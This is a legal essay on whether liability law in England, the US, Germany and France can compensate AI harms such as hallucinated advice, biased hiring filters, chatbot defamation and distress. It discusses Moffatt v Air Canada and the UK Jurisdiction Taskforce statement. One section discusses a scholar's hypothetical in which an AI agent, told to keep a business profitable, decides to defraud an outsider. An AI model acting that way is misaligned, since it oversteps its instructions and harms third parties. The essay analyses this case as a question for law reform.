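# Can liability law compensate diffuse and immaterial harms caused by AI systems?

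## What a claim for compensation requires, and which AI harms fit it badly

Liability law sets out when a person or company must pay for harm it has caused to someone else. Its two main branches are contract law and tort law. Contract law deals with broken agreements, and usually only the parties to an agreement can rely on it. Tort law deals with wrongs between people who may have no agreement, such as when a driver hits a cyclist. Both branches are much older than computers, and tort law developed mainly around physical injury and property damage.

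AI systems can cause physical injury too, but much of the harm that people attribute to them is of other kinds: money lost on wrong advice, an application that a program rejected unfairly, a false accusation in a chatbot's answer, or unease about where a medical file has gone. To get compensation for any of these, a claimant has to meet several conditions, and the claim fails if any one of them is not met.

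### The steps of a tort claim

Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her ankle. To claim compensation, she first needs a *protected interest*, something the law protects from interference by others. Bodily integrity qualifies everywhere. The Principles of European Tort Law, a model code by a group of legal scholars, rank life, bodily and mental integrity, dignity and liberty highest, with property below them. Purely financial interests may get less protection still. In English and American negligence law, which covers harm through carelessness, courts do much of this sorting through the *duty of care*, the legal obligation to take reasonable care to spare a given person a given kind of harm. Without a duty the claim fails, even if the defendant was careless and the loss is real.

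The pedestrian also needs a legal reason for the company to bear her loss. Wendehorst (2022), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the reasons that European legal systems accept into four groups. Fault liability requires intent or negligence. Non-compliance liability requires the breach of a particular law meant at least partly to prevent that type of harm. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is an example. Defect liability requires a shortcoming in the product, regardless of who was to blame for it. Strict liability, in Wendehorst's narrow sense, requires little more than causation, and many countries impose it on operators of aircraft, railways or cars. Most lawyers use "strict liability" more broadly, for any liability that does not require proof of fault, including liability for defective products.

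AI makes both fault and defects harder to show. Software built with machine learning can react to new situations in ways nobody predicted, and it is difficult to trace a bad output to a flaw in the code or a careless step in development. Wendehorst therefore considers fault liability a poor match for AI risks and doubts that defect liability is wholly satisfactory either. Strict liability would remove much of the difficulty for the pedestrian, but it would help less where the strict rule does not cover the kind of loss someone has suffered.

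The claimant must also prove causation, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Lavy, Munden and colleagues considered causation in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written in July 2026 for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for technology. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafters, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that they see no particular difficulty in applying the test to AI in general, although they count opaque AI decisions among the hardest cases. Where the test is too rigid, a court may ask instead whether the defendant materially contributed to the damage. This approach is reasonable for a broken ankle, where everyone agrees that something went wrong and the dispute is over the cause, but a rejected job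 applicant often cannot establish that anything went wrong.

*Damage* is the loss itself, which must already have happened. In negligence, a risk that has not yet hurt anyone normally gives no grounds for a claim. Some legal systems also apply a *de minimis threshold*, a minimum seriousness below which a court awards nothing. The remedy is usually a sum of money. It has a compensatory function, to make good the claimant's loss, and may also have a deterrent function, to change the defendant's future behaviour. A court has much less to guide it in valuing a fortnight's anxiety than in valuing an ankle injury, for which there are hospital bills, lost wages and a long record of earlier awards for pain.

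The steps are broadly the same across Europe and the United States, but their legal sources differ. In common law systems, such as those of England and most of the United States, judges developed tort law case by case as a set of separate wrongs, such as negligence and defamation, each with its own conditions. Civil law systems, such as those of France and Germany, start from a code. *The scope of protection by tort law, liberal rights, pure economic loss* (2022) contrasts the French code, which lets courts decide which interests deserve protection, with the German code, which lists them. The French approach is more flexible, while the German one makes results easier to predict. EU legislation such as the GDPR adds further claims to those available under national rules.

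### Contract and the chain of suppliers

With most AI products, it is less clear whom to sue than with a robot on the pavement, which has an obvious owner. The *developer* builds the model or system, and the *deployer* uses it in a business or public service. Between them, other firms may supply data, build an application on somebody else's model, or host the result. The system affects its users and also people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose CV it ranks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identifies this spread of responsibility, and the difficulty of tracing a harm to its source, as problems for liability.

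Companies in the supply chain mostly use contracts to set performance standards, cap what they owe one another and pass losses up or down the chain. Contract law also compensates financial loss more readily than tort law does, since most agreements are about money. A customer who paid for advice that turned out to be wrong may therefore do better to sue for breach of contract. But the provider usually wrote the terms, which may disclaim accuracy, although consumer law limits the effect of such clauses. Outsiders have no contract to rely on. For example, an applicant rejected by an AI filter has normally made no agreement with the company that built it.

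Outsiders can claim only in tort, where much depends on the defendant's position in the chain from developer to user. On Whittaker's account of English law, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. The AI system itself cannot be liable because it has no legal personality, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its comments on the consultation draft.

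*Hallucinations* are false statements that an AI model generates and presents as fact. Because they arise in the model, the developer is often best placed to reduce them. But a claim is easier to establish against the business that offered the chatbot to its customers, particularly if that business presented the chatbot as speaking on its behalf.

### Diffuse, non-material and purely economic harm

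Three terms describe the harms that cause most of the difficulty, and they are easy to run together.

*Diffuse harm* is harm spread over many people, each of whom loses little or cannot tell that he or she was affected. *Non-material damage*, also called immaterial damage, is damage that is not a loss of money or property, such as distress, loss of reputation or loss of control over data. *Pure economic loss* is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property. Wendehorst illustrates the last with a pair of cases. If medical AI causes an operation to fail, the hospital bill is an economic loss but not a pure one, because it follows from an injury. If AI manipulates consumers into buying overpriced products, the loss is pure. (Wendehorst adds that some people call pure economic loss "immaterial harm" as well, which does not help.)

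"Diffuse" describes how a harm is distributed, while the other two terms describe what it consists of. A firm that loses two million euros because an AI tool misvalued a building suffers a pure economic loss that is not diffuse. If a dosing program leaves a million patients slightly nauseous, the harm is diffuse but entirely physical. One event can also cause several kinds of damage. Someone who is falsely accused, for example, may lose both their reputation and their job.

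A claimant's chance of compensation depends partly on the type of loss. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which covers chatbots that people use as friends or partners, notes that American tort law offers fewer remedies for purely emotional harm. It also offers fewer remedies for purely financial losses when a user agreement partly defines the customer's rights, though state laws against unfair and deceptive practices may partly fill that gap.

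Four invented examples cover most of the ground.

| Example | Kind of harm | Where the claim is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice:** a chatbot's error costs 1,000,000 users 50 euros each | Pure economic loss, diffuse | Protected interest: negligence law seldom covers financial loss alone. Remedy: 50 euros does not pay for a lawsuit |
| **Hiring filter:** a program rejects one group slightly too often | Lost income and unequal treatment, diffuse | Causation: an applicant can rarely show that a fair filter would have decided differently |
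| **Invented crime:** a chatbot attributes a crime to a named person | Non-material, sometimes with lost income; one victim | Fault and damage: the developer may say that it took reasonable care, or that nobody believed the statement |
| **Data worry:** a disclosure of personal data leads to months of worry | Non-material; diffuse if the disclosure affects many people | Damage: a court may doubt that worry counts, or award very little |

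These are tendencies, and the details of a case can reverse them. The losses from the wrong advice total 50 million euros, and a collective action can sometimes combine the individual claims. The applicant's claim over the hiring filter looks stronger under EU law than the table suggests. Wendehorst explains that once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But the claimant still needs those facts, which are usually in the employer's or the software company's records. The claim over the invented crime is probably the strongest of the four in England. Whittaker reports that businesses which use AI to publish content will most likely be liable as commercial publishers, and that several common defences do not apply if no human reviewed the text.

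### Which AI harms reach US federal courts

Examples like these show where a claim could fail, but not which claims people bring in practice. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, July 2026) is the most systematic count so far. It covers opinions of US federal courts, the written decisions in which judges give their reasons. Yu, Hutson and two colleagues at the University of Washington searched the government's public archive and found 727 opinions with the term "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. One of the team read them all and discarded 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 from 2006 to April 2026. The researchers developed their categories on five random batches of ten cases and used the language model GPT-5 to sort the rest. They then checked a further 50 by hand, and their sorting closely matched the model's.

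The biggest category has little to do with compensation. In 217 opinions AI came up as a tool of litigation, typically because somebody had filed a document that a chatbot wrote. The other 342 break down as follows:

- intellectual property: 135
- consumer protection, including misled investors: 86
- data protection: 43
- harmful conduct, where tort law or a similar wrong is the main basis of the claim: 38
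- discrimination and civil rights: 22
- competition: 18

Tort is the main legal theory in roughly one in nine disputes about AI itself, and some of those are between businesses. In one, a company complained that others had used its AI service without paying.

Yu and Hutson then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26 percent of the incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale make up another 8.5 percent. Neither category has a clear counterpart among the court categories. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups account for 15 percent of incidents but only 4 percent of opinions, or 6 percent when cases about AI in litigation are excluded. Intellectual property is more common in the opinions, with 135 opinions compared with two incidents in the closest category.

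Their explanation is that outcomes in federal court depend more on which harms existing statutes recognise than on where AI does harm. Plaintiffs look for conduct they have a clear legal basis to sue over, such as how a company collected its data or what it promised in its marketing. An Illinois statute on biometric data is popular because it lets people sue over the unauthorised collection of their facial geometry and provides for *statutory damages*, a fixed sum per violation that is payable without proof of the amount lost. Other cases end before the court examines the harm. The defendant may invoke an arbitration clause or argue that the plaintiff lacks *standing*, which requires a concrete injury to the plaintiff. It may also rely on Section 230, the federal statute that protects online platforms from liability for what third parties post. In *Force v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court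 held that Section 230 barred claims over the algorithmic recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks, so it never examined whether the recommendations had caused harm.

Yu and Hutson see two further obstacles to discrimination claims. Harms that are both diffuse and individual make it hard to certify a class, and the law often requires proof of intent, which is hard to find in an opaque program. The point about intent holds for constitutional claims against public bodies but is too strong for employers, because the federal statute on employment discrimination also allows claims based on a practice's unequal effect.

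The gap between incidents and opinions is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The search would have missed opinions that use only terms like "algorithm" or "automated decision system", as opinions about hiring or welfare software might well do. The sample also excludes state courts, which hear most American tort cases, and cases that settled without a written opinion. The incident database doesn't cover every incident either.

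English lawyers sound more confident. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that victims have remedies even without AI-specific legislation. This conflicts with the American findings less than it seems to, because the Taskforce described which claims an English court should accept, while Yu and Hutson counted the claims that reached a judge's written decision. A legally sound claim may still not be worth bringing. The Taskforce's statement also excludes data protection and the use of AI by public authorities, where a good part of non-material damage occurs.

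### A harm that nobody can sensibly sue over

Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports how seven AI products answered common voter questions before the US midterm elections of November 2026. A research firm asked the questions, using the wording of popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The nonprofit, which commissioned the research, judged that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. One in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. A separate study, States United's *AI and Elections*, also found incomplete and inconsistent answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI, although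 accuracy was improving.

These figures count answers, and nobody knows how many voters acted on the answers. But if a million people had each asked one such question, 5.9 percent would be 59,000 potentially misleading answers.

A voter who trusted a wrong deadline from an AI system and missed the election might have no claim, because it is doubtful that the developer owed a duty of care over a free answer to a general question. The voter would also have to prove that they intended to vote and that they suffered a loss, but they lost no money and a vote has no lawful price. One ballot would almost certainly not have changed the result. The more serious damage is that the electorate differs slightly from the one that would otherwise have turned out. Everyone shares that damage, so no individual can claim it as their own injury. Spanish speakers have even less chance of a remedy. In the same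 research, 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, against 14 percent of the same questions in English, and tort law rarely imposes liability for declining to answer.

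## Financial loss without injury or property damage

Financial loss caused by a wrong answer is one of the hardest losses to recover in negligence law, even though it is easier to quantify than the loss of a vote. English and American courts usually reject claims for pure economic loss, even when the loss was foreseeable, unless the claimant and the defendant had some special relationship. This rule long predates chatbots, and it is now the main obstacle for a person who loses money because of a chatbot's mistake.

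### The rule and its main exception

In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to an English steel factory, stopping production for more than fourteen hours and spoiling the metal in the furnace. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory 368 pounds for the spoiled metal and 400 pounds for the lost profit on it, but nothing for the 1,767 pounds it would have earned on four more melts during the outage. The contractors' carelessness caused all three losses, but only the first two followed from damage to the factory's property.

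The US Supreme Court had taken the same position in *Robins Dry Dock v Flint* (1927). A dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship could not use it for about two weeks. Justice Holmes rejected the company's claim because the company's only interest in the ship was a contract with the owner, which the dock did not know about.

*Ultramares v Touche* (1931), a New York case, is closer to a case about a chatbot because it concerned careless words. The accounting firm Touche certified the accounts of an insolvent rubber importer and gave it 32 copies to show to lenders and others. Ultramares relied on the accounts to lend the importer money, and lost it. Judge Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because he feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He sent the fraud claim back for a new trial because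 an auditor who vouches for accounts without any real basis may be committing fraud.

The main exception in English law comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked, through its own bank, whether a client was creditworthy. The client's bank, Heller, gave a favourable answer, but the client collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that people who give information or advice can owe a duty of care if they assume responsibility towards someone who reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost the case because Heller had marked its answer "without responsibility". The warnings that developers now put under chatbot windows serve a similar function. American courts have a comparable exception, mainly for people who supply information professionally to a limited group they intend to guide.

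### A German list and a French general clause

German law reaches much the same result by listing the interests it protects. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code (BGB) makes a person liable for carelessly or deliberately injuring somebody's life, body, health, freedom, property or "other right". Wealth as such is not on the list, so a user who only loses money on a chatbot's advice has no claim under it. Under section 675(2), giving advice does not by itself make anyone liable for the consequences of following it.

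Two other provisions allow claims for losses outside the list. Section 823(2) gives a claim to people harmed by the breach of a law that exists to protect them, and some of those laws, such as the criminal ban on fraud, protect money. Section 826 also protects wealth. It makes people liable if they intentionally harm another person in a way that offends good morals, and knowingly accepting the harm as a possible result counts as intent.

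German courts have used both provisions against faulty software on a large scale. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice held Volkswagen liable under section 826 to the buyer of a diesel car with software that cheated emissions tests. In 2023 it allowed claims under section 823(2) against carmakers that had only been careless, for between 5 and 15 percent of the purchase price. It could do so because the EU Court of Justice had read the EU's vehicle approval rules as protecting individual buyers. It is unclear whether any duty in the EU's AI Act protects individual users in the same way. Section 826 will seldom help against hallucinations, because developers are generally trying to reduce them.

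In France, Article 1240 of the Civil Code obliges anyone whose fault causes damage to another person to repair it, and under Article 1241 carelessness is enough. Neither article distinguishes financial loss from physical injury. Judges limit claims through other conditions, especially that the damage be certain and result directly from the fault.

In principle, this gives claimants a better chance in France than in the other three countries. But French law does not normally let one party to a contract sue the other in tort for breaching it, and most chatbot users have accepted the developer's terms. The general clause is therefore most useful to claimants who have no contract with the developer, such as a hotel that loses bookings because a chatbot told travellers it had closed.

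### How well the reasons for the rule fit a chatbot

Cardozo's fear of unlimited liability seems especially relevant to a chatbot, which can give the same wrong answer to any number of people for purposes the developer never learns. Most of the million users in the earlier example lost little, but one of them might have been using the answer to price a company. A large number of victims is not enough to rule out liability, since a carmaker owes compensation to everyone its faulty brakes injure. The class of potential victims is also less indeterminate than it was for Touche, which could not know who would read its certificate. A developer often has an account for each user and a record of each answer, but doesn't know how much money depends on the answer. That is a good reason to cap liability or exclude unusually large losses, but a weak reason to deny all compensation.

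Some economists defend the rule on the ground that many financial losses are only transfers. While one steel factory stands idle, its competitors may sell more steel, so society as a whole loses less than the claimant does. If defendants had to pay the claimant's full loss, they might spend too much on precautions. Some chatbot errors also cause transfers. A saver who chooses the worse of two accounts because a chatbot invented an interest rate loses roughly what the bank gains. Other errors waste real resources, as when someone spends a fortnight applying for a grant that does not exist. Even when the loss is only a transfer, the economists' argument concerns deterrence, and the saver remains uncompensated.

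The remaining argument is that people can protect their finances better by contract. This is largely right for a company that builds an application on a developer's model, since it can test the model, negotiate a warranty and buy insurance. Consumers can do little of this, since they accept standard terms without negotiating and have little idea how often the system is wrong on the kind of question they are asking. Outsiders have no contract at all. The case for the rule is therefore good between businesses and considerably weaker for consumers, although courts apply it to both.

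### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known award for a chatbot's wrong answer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), depended on the exception. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case as a small claim. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought tickets in both directions and applied within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

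The tribunal treated Moffatt's claim as negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt had no lawyer and did not use the term. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship as service provider and consumer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable, because it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also invoked its contract terms but did not produce them, so the tribunal rejected that defence as unproven.

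The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Two sums in the decision are each out by ten dollars in the airline's favour, so the award was 20 dollars too low. The tribunal's measure of the loss is also slightly odd. It said it aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, and Moffatt's evidence was that they would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. But it awarded them the discount, as if the statement had been true, which is closer to the remedy for a broken promise.

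The decision is weak authority for later cases. Business Law Today points out that it does not come from a court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of private law scholars, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Low (2024), replying in the same thread, wondered what the missing contract terms were and whether they would have been enforceable against a consumer. The finding of carelessness rested almost entirely on the contradiction between the chatbot and the linked page, because Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the result as an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools.

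Even if other courts follow the decision, its reasoning applies to the deployer, not to the developer of the underlying model. Air Canada owed a duty because it was selling flights to Moffatt, and it was responsible for the chatbot's words because they appeared on its own site. A company that supplies a model for such a chatbot sells nothing to the passenger. An airline seeking to recover the 812 dollars from the supplier would have to rely on their contract.

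### How English courts would probably decide

Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement of July 2026 is only a prediction of how courts would decide this question, though judges may well follow it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

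For financial loss, the Taskforce follows *Hedley Byrne*. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, a law firm's summary of the January draft, explains that the claimant needs a special relationship with the defendant in which the defendant assumed responsibility. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* adds that this will generally involve either a professional who uses AI or a statement by a chatbot.

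Clients of professionals are in a better position. Lawyers, auditors and surveyors already owe their clients reasonable care, and they may be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model or fail to check its output for hallucinations. They may even be negligent for not using AI. Enyo Law repeats the Taskforce's example of an auditor with too many similar transactions for a human to review individually. A client who loses money because a lawyer relied on an invented precedent therefore has a fairly ordinary claim. If the client had got the same precedent directly from a chatbot, no one in the chain would clearly have owed them a duty.

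Claims over false chatbot output depend on whose statement the output is. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the Taskforce's view that a developer is unlikely to be "making a statement" to the chatbot's users, so the business that deploys it is easier to hold liable. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* adds that someone who passes on output as AI-generated, without any knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. The claimant must also show carelessness, which the Taskforce would judge more by how people designed, tested and deployed the system than by the false statement itself.

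According to HSF Kramer's summary of the draft, a developer also generally owes a duty only if it knew people were likely to act on the information for a known purpose. A tax chatbot sold to small businesses might meet this condition, but a general chatbot asked a tax question probably would not. However, a provider that disclaims its outputs may still make implied representations about how it developed or tested the tool, and a claimant might be able to show that those were false.

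One passage of the Statement sounds much more favourable to claimants, but it matters only once there is a duty of care, which the user of a general chatbot usually can't establish for purely financial loss. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's view that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Read alone, this would cover most hallucinations, since everyone in the industry knows that language models sometimes make things up. However, Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places the passage in the discussion of causation, where the question is whether the system's own behaviour breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm.

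Proof is a smaller problem. The user can normally save the wrong answer, but it may remain uncertain whether better testing or safeguards would have prevented it. A&O Shearman reports that experts could run simulations with different safeguards, and that a court may draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records caused the uncertainty. The looser test of material contribution is meant for harm that several wrongdoers cause together. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) repeats the Taskforce's example of two plants, one run by AI, whose combined waste pushes a river's pollution over a threshold. The test therefore seldom fits a case in which one user relied on one answer. If the user was partly at fault, for instance by ignoring a warning, the court can reduce the damages, though Enyo Law expects this to happen less often for consumers than for businesses.

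Lavy, who chaired the drafting committee, told Legal IT Insider that English law offers "a coherent framework for analysing where responsibility should fall". That claim is narrower than the headline that English law suffices. A coherent framework can still leave a loss with the person who suffered it, and the Taskforce accepts that this is the normal result when there is no fault or contractual promise. Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* reports continuing uncertainty that needs government action. Existing law is not sufficient for anyone who thinks a consumer should be able to recover 50 euros lost by relying on a general chatbot's advice.

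### The fraudulent model and the parrot

Ramakrishnan, an American critic of the existing law, concentrates on more extreme cases in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for holding AI developers liable, but finds "remedial black holes" in it where almost everyone would expect a remedy and the law provides none.

In the main example, a user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent decides to defraud an innocent person. Suppose the developer tested the agent carelessly. The victim has lost only money and has no special relationship with the developer, so the developer is in the same legal position as the accountants in *Ultramares*. The victim also cannot easily sue for fraud, because no human intended to deceive anyone.

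Ramakrishnan uses a hypothetical parrot to show what is odd about the existing rule on duty. A famous stock trader also trains parrots, and one escapes and starts making plausible remarks about the market. Somebody buys shares because of these remarks and loses money. The trader is plainly not liable, even if it was foreseeable that a listener would do this. Most people would see a great difference between the parrot and an AI agent that a company built and released, but the rule does not distinguish between them.

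One possible solution is to hold the developer responsible for the model's wrongs, as an employer is for an employee's. Ramakrishnan rejects this as the general answer. It would not fit a model that users download and run themselves, because the model no longer acts for its developer. It would also not cover other careless firms in the supply chain, such as a testing company that overlooked the model's tendency to commit fraud.

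Alternatively, negligence law could impose a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to create and release AI agents that behave in ways that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did the same. Ramakrishnan gives several grounds for this duty. Many developers have publicly promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, which may be part of the reason governments have held back from regulation. Victims depend heavily on the developer's care. Developers also have a closer connection to their agents than employers have to employees, because they made the agents. *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners* (2023) is a partial precedent. In that case, New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders. The bank had known, or should have known, that this employee was a particular risk.

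Ramakrishnan considers a general duty to avoid causing financial loss far too broad, and thinks that even a narrower duty not to enable fraud would go too far. Under that duty, a programmer who teaches a teenager to code would face a lawsuit if the teenager later used the skill to defraud people online. The proposed duty avoids this by covering only misconduct by AI agents that the defendant helped to create or supply.

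A second proposal concerns proof of carelessness. Under the *malfunction doctrine*, a plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for the plaintiff but would not have to. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Product liability law already has a rule of this kind, and it would help here because most experts on frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them or depend on them for access. But the doctrine would not create a duty of care, so for financial loss it would be useful only if courts had accepted the first proposal or some other basis for that duty.

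Together, the proposals would help victims of a fraudulent agent but not most victims of ordinary hallucination. A chatbot that gives the wrong deadline for a tax return is most like an adviser who made an honest mistake, which is neither deceit nor a crime. A claimant could reply that fraud includes statements made without caring whether they are true, and that a model that invents a source does something similar. This argument might work for some fabrications, but it would stretch an analogy that Ramakrishnan reserves for serious wrongdoing. The duty would also, at least initially, cover only victims who reasonably relied on the statement.

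Ramakrishnan leaves open two ways to extend liability further. Courts could base the duty on clear safety expectations instead of intentional wrongs, which might cover a product that its maker advertised as reliable for tax questions. They could also borrow from contract law. In Ramakrishnan's example, a small business uses a model for customer service, and the model mistakenly makes an offer that a customer accepts and relies on. Neither contract law nor the law of agency seems to make the business liable, so perhaps the careless developer should be. In *Moffatt*, however, the tribunal held the business liable for misrepresentation. If other courts do the same, the customer will have less need to sue the developer.

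### What terms of service exclude

Even where a user would otherwise have a claim, the provider's terms may remove or reduce it. A statement that the provider takes no responsibility for its answers helps to prevent a duty from arising, as it did for Heller. The terms can also exclude particular losses or cap the total. OpenAI's standard terms of late 2024, for example, limited its liability to 100 dollars or the customer's payments over the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. A user who lost 50,000 euros could therefore recover only a small part of it, though the cap would not affect a claim for 50 euros.

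American courts generally enforce such clauses, with exceptions for grossly unfair terms and, in many states, for gross negligence. European law gives consumers more protection. Under the EU's directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. In Germany, standard terms cannot exclude liability to consumers for gross negligence. British law also limits disclaimers like the one in *Hedley Byrne*. In *Smith v Bush* (1989), the House of Lords held that a surveyor who had valued a modest house for a mortgage lender could not rely on a disclaimer against the buyer, because the disclaimer was unreasonable. But the surveyor knew which house it was and that the buyer would probably rely on the valuation, whereas the developer of a general chatbot doesn't know what its users will do with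 an answer or how much depends on it.

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 helps most against a deployer that sells a service. A trader's statements to a consumer about the service become terms of the contract if the consumer takes them into account when deciding to buy, and the trader cannot contract out of its obligation to use reasonable care and skill. An English customer in Moffatt's position might therefore sue for breach of contract without proving carelessness, if the court treated the chatbot's words as the trader's. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise businesses to tell users that the chatbot is AI, that its output may be wrong and that it does not represent the organisation's views. Such a notice may well protect a business whose chatbot answers general questions. It is less convincing when the chatbot explains the company's own refund policy, since customers have few better places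 to ask.

Unfair-terms law is less useful against the developer of a general chatbot. A warning that answers may contain errors partly describes what the provider is offering, and the EU directive largely exempts clear descriptions of a contract's main subject from the fairness test. Striking out an exclusion clause also does not create the missing duty of care. EU law on digital services requires the quality that consumers can reasonably expect, including for many services provided in exchange for personal data instead of money. Under that law, consumers can have the service corrected, get a price reduction (which is zero for a free chatbot) or end the contract, but damages are left to national law.

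## Distress and psychological harm

Courts limit claims for distress much as they limit claims for pure economic loss. A person usually gets no compensation for fear, humiliation or misery caused by someone else's carelessness, unless the distress accompanies another injury or amounts to an illness. Courts developed these rules in cases about railway accidents, car crashes and a football disaster, and the rules don't fit well with programs that regularly talk to people about their feelings.

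### The English and American rules

Distress is easiest to claim alongside another harm. If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's ankle, she gets compensation for pain and distress as well as her hospital bills. If the robot stops just short of her instead, she might lose just as much sleep but have no claim.

English negligence law does not compensate distress alone unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness, such as clinical depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. In *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating* (2007), employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, which left harmless scars on their lungs and made them justifiably afraid of developing a fatal disease. The House of Lords awarded no damages for this fear. One man had developed clinical depression, but his claim also failed because his employer could not have foreseen that a person of ordinary fortitude would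 react that way.

American states vary more. Many once required a physical impact, and some still require physical symptoms. Others adopted the *zone-of-danger rule*, which allows a claim for the shock of nearly being hit. In *Dillon v Legg* (1968), a driver killed a small girl in front of her mother and sister. The sister was closer to the car, so under that rule she could perhaps claim, while the mother a few yards away could not. The California Supreme Court found this absurd and let the mother's claim proceed. It told courts to consider how near a bystander was to the accident, whether she saw it herself and how closely she was related to the victim. In 1989 the court turned these factors into strict requirements.

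*The Supreme Court looks de Novo at Secondary Victim claims* (Lloyd and Bagot, 2024) explains that English law starts from the position that nobody can claim for harm to another person. One exception covers people who become mentally ill after witnessing the harm. *Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police* (1991) limited this exception to people who had a close tie of love and affection to the victim, were near the event and perceived it with their own senses. The claimants had lost relatives in the crush at the Hillsborough football stadium, and all of them failed. Some had watched on television, and one man was in the stadium when two of his brothers died but had not proved that he was close to them.

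In *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), the UK Supreme Court narrowed the exception by requiring claimants to have witnessed an accident, but widened it by no longer requiring them to prove a sudden shock or a horrifying event. Devereux Chambers' *Supreme Court hand down Judgment in Secondary Victim Case* summarises an accident as an unexpected or unintended event that injures someone by "violent external means". Two girls had seen their father collapse and die of a heart attack, and claimed that a hospital had missed his heart disease more than a year before. The court rejected their claim by six to one because they had not witnessed an accident. *Accidents, Crises, and Events in the Supreme Court* (2025) objects that earlier cases did not require an accident and that the concept is less clear than the majority believed.

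Chatbot cases will test how clear the accident requirement is. If a mother found her son dead after months of conversations with a chatbot, an English court would have to decide whether his suicide counted as an accident. In California, she would normally have had to be present when he died to recover for her distress. She may have a separate claim for wrongful death, but it pays little for distress. English law gives a few close relatives a fixed sum for bereavement, which the government set at 15,120 pounds in 2020. California compensates parents for the loss of a child's companionship but not for grief.

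The rules are looser for intentional harm. American courts compensate severe distress without a diagnosis if the defendant caused it intentionally or recklessly through outrageous conduct. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes the test for companion chatbots as whether the company "knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe emotional harm" and went beyond the bounds of human decency. Making a chatbot affectionate to keep subscribers will rarely meet that test, although evidence that the company ignored internal warnings might help a claimant. English law, by contrast, has required physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness since *Rhodes v OPO* (2015), even when the defendant inflicted the distress deliberately.

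### Moral damage in France, and narrower rules in Germany and India

French courts treat distress, which they call moral damage, as a loss like any other. The general clause on fault covers it, without a list of qualifying illnesses. In 1962 the Court of Cassation approved compensation for a man's distress at the electrocution of his racehorse, Lunus, on top of the animal's market value. Since 2010 the same court has allowed asbestos workers to claim for anxiety about future illness, although English workers with the same complaint recovered nothing in *Rothwell*.

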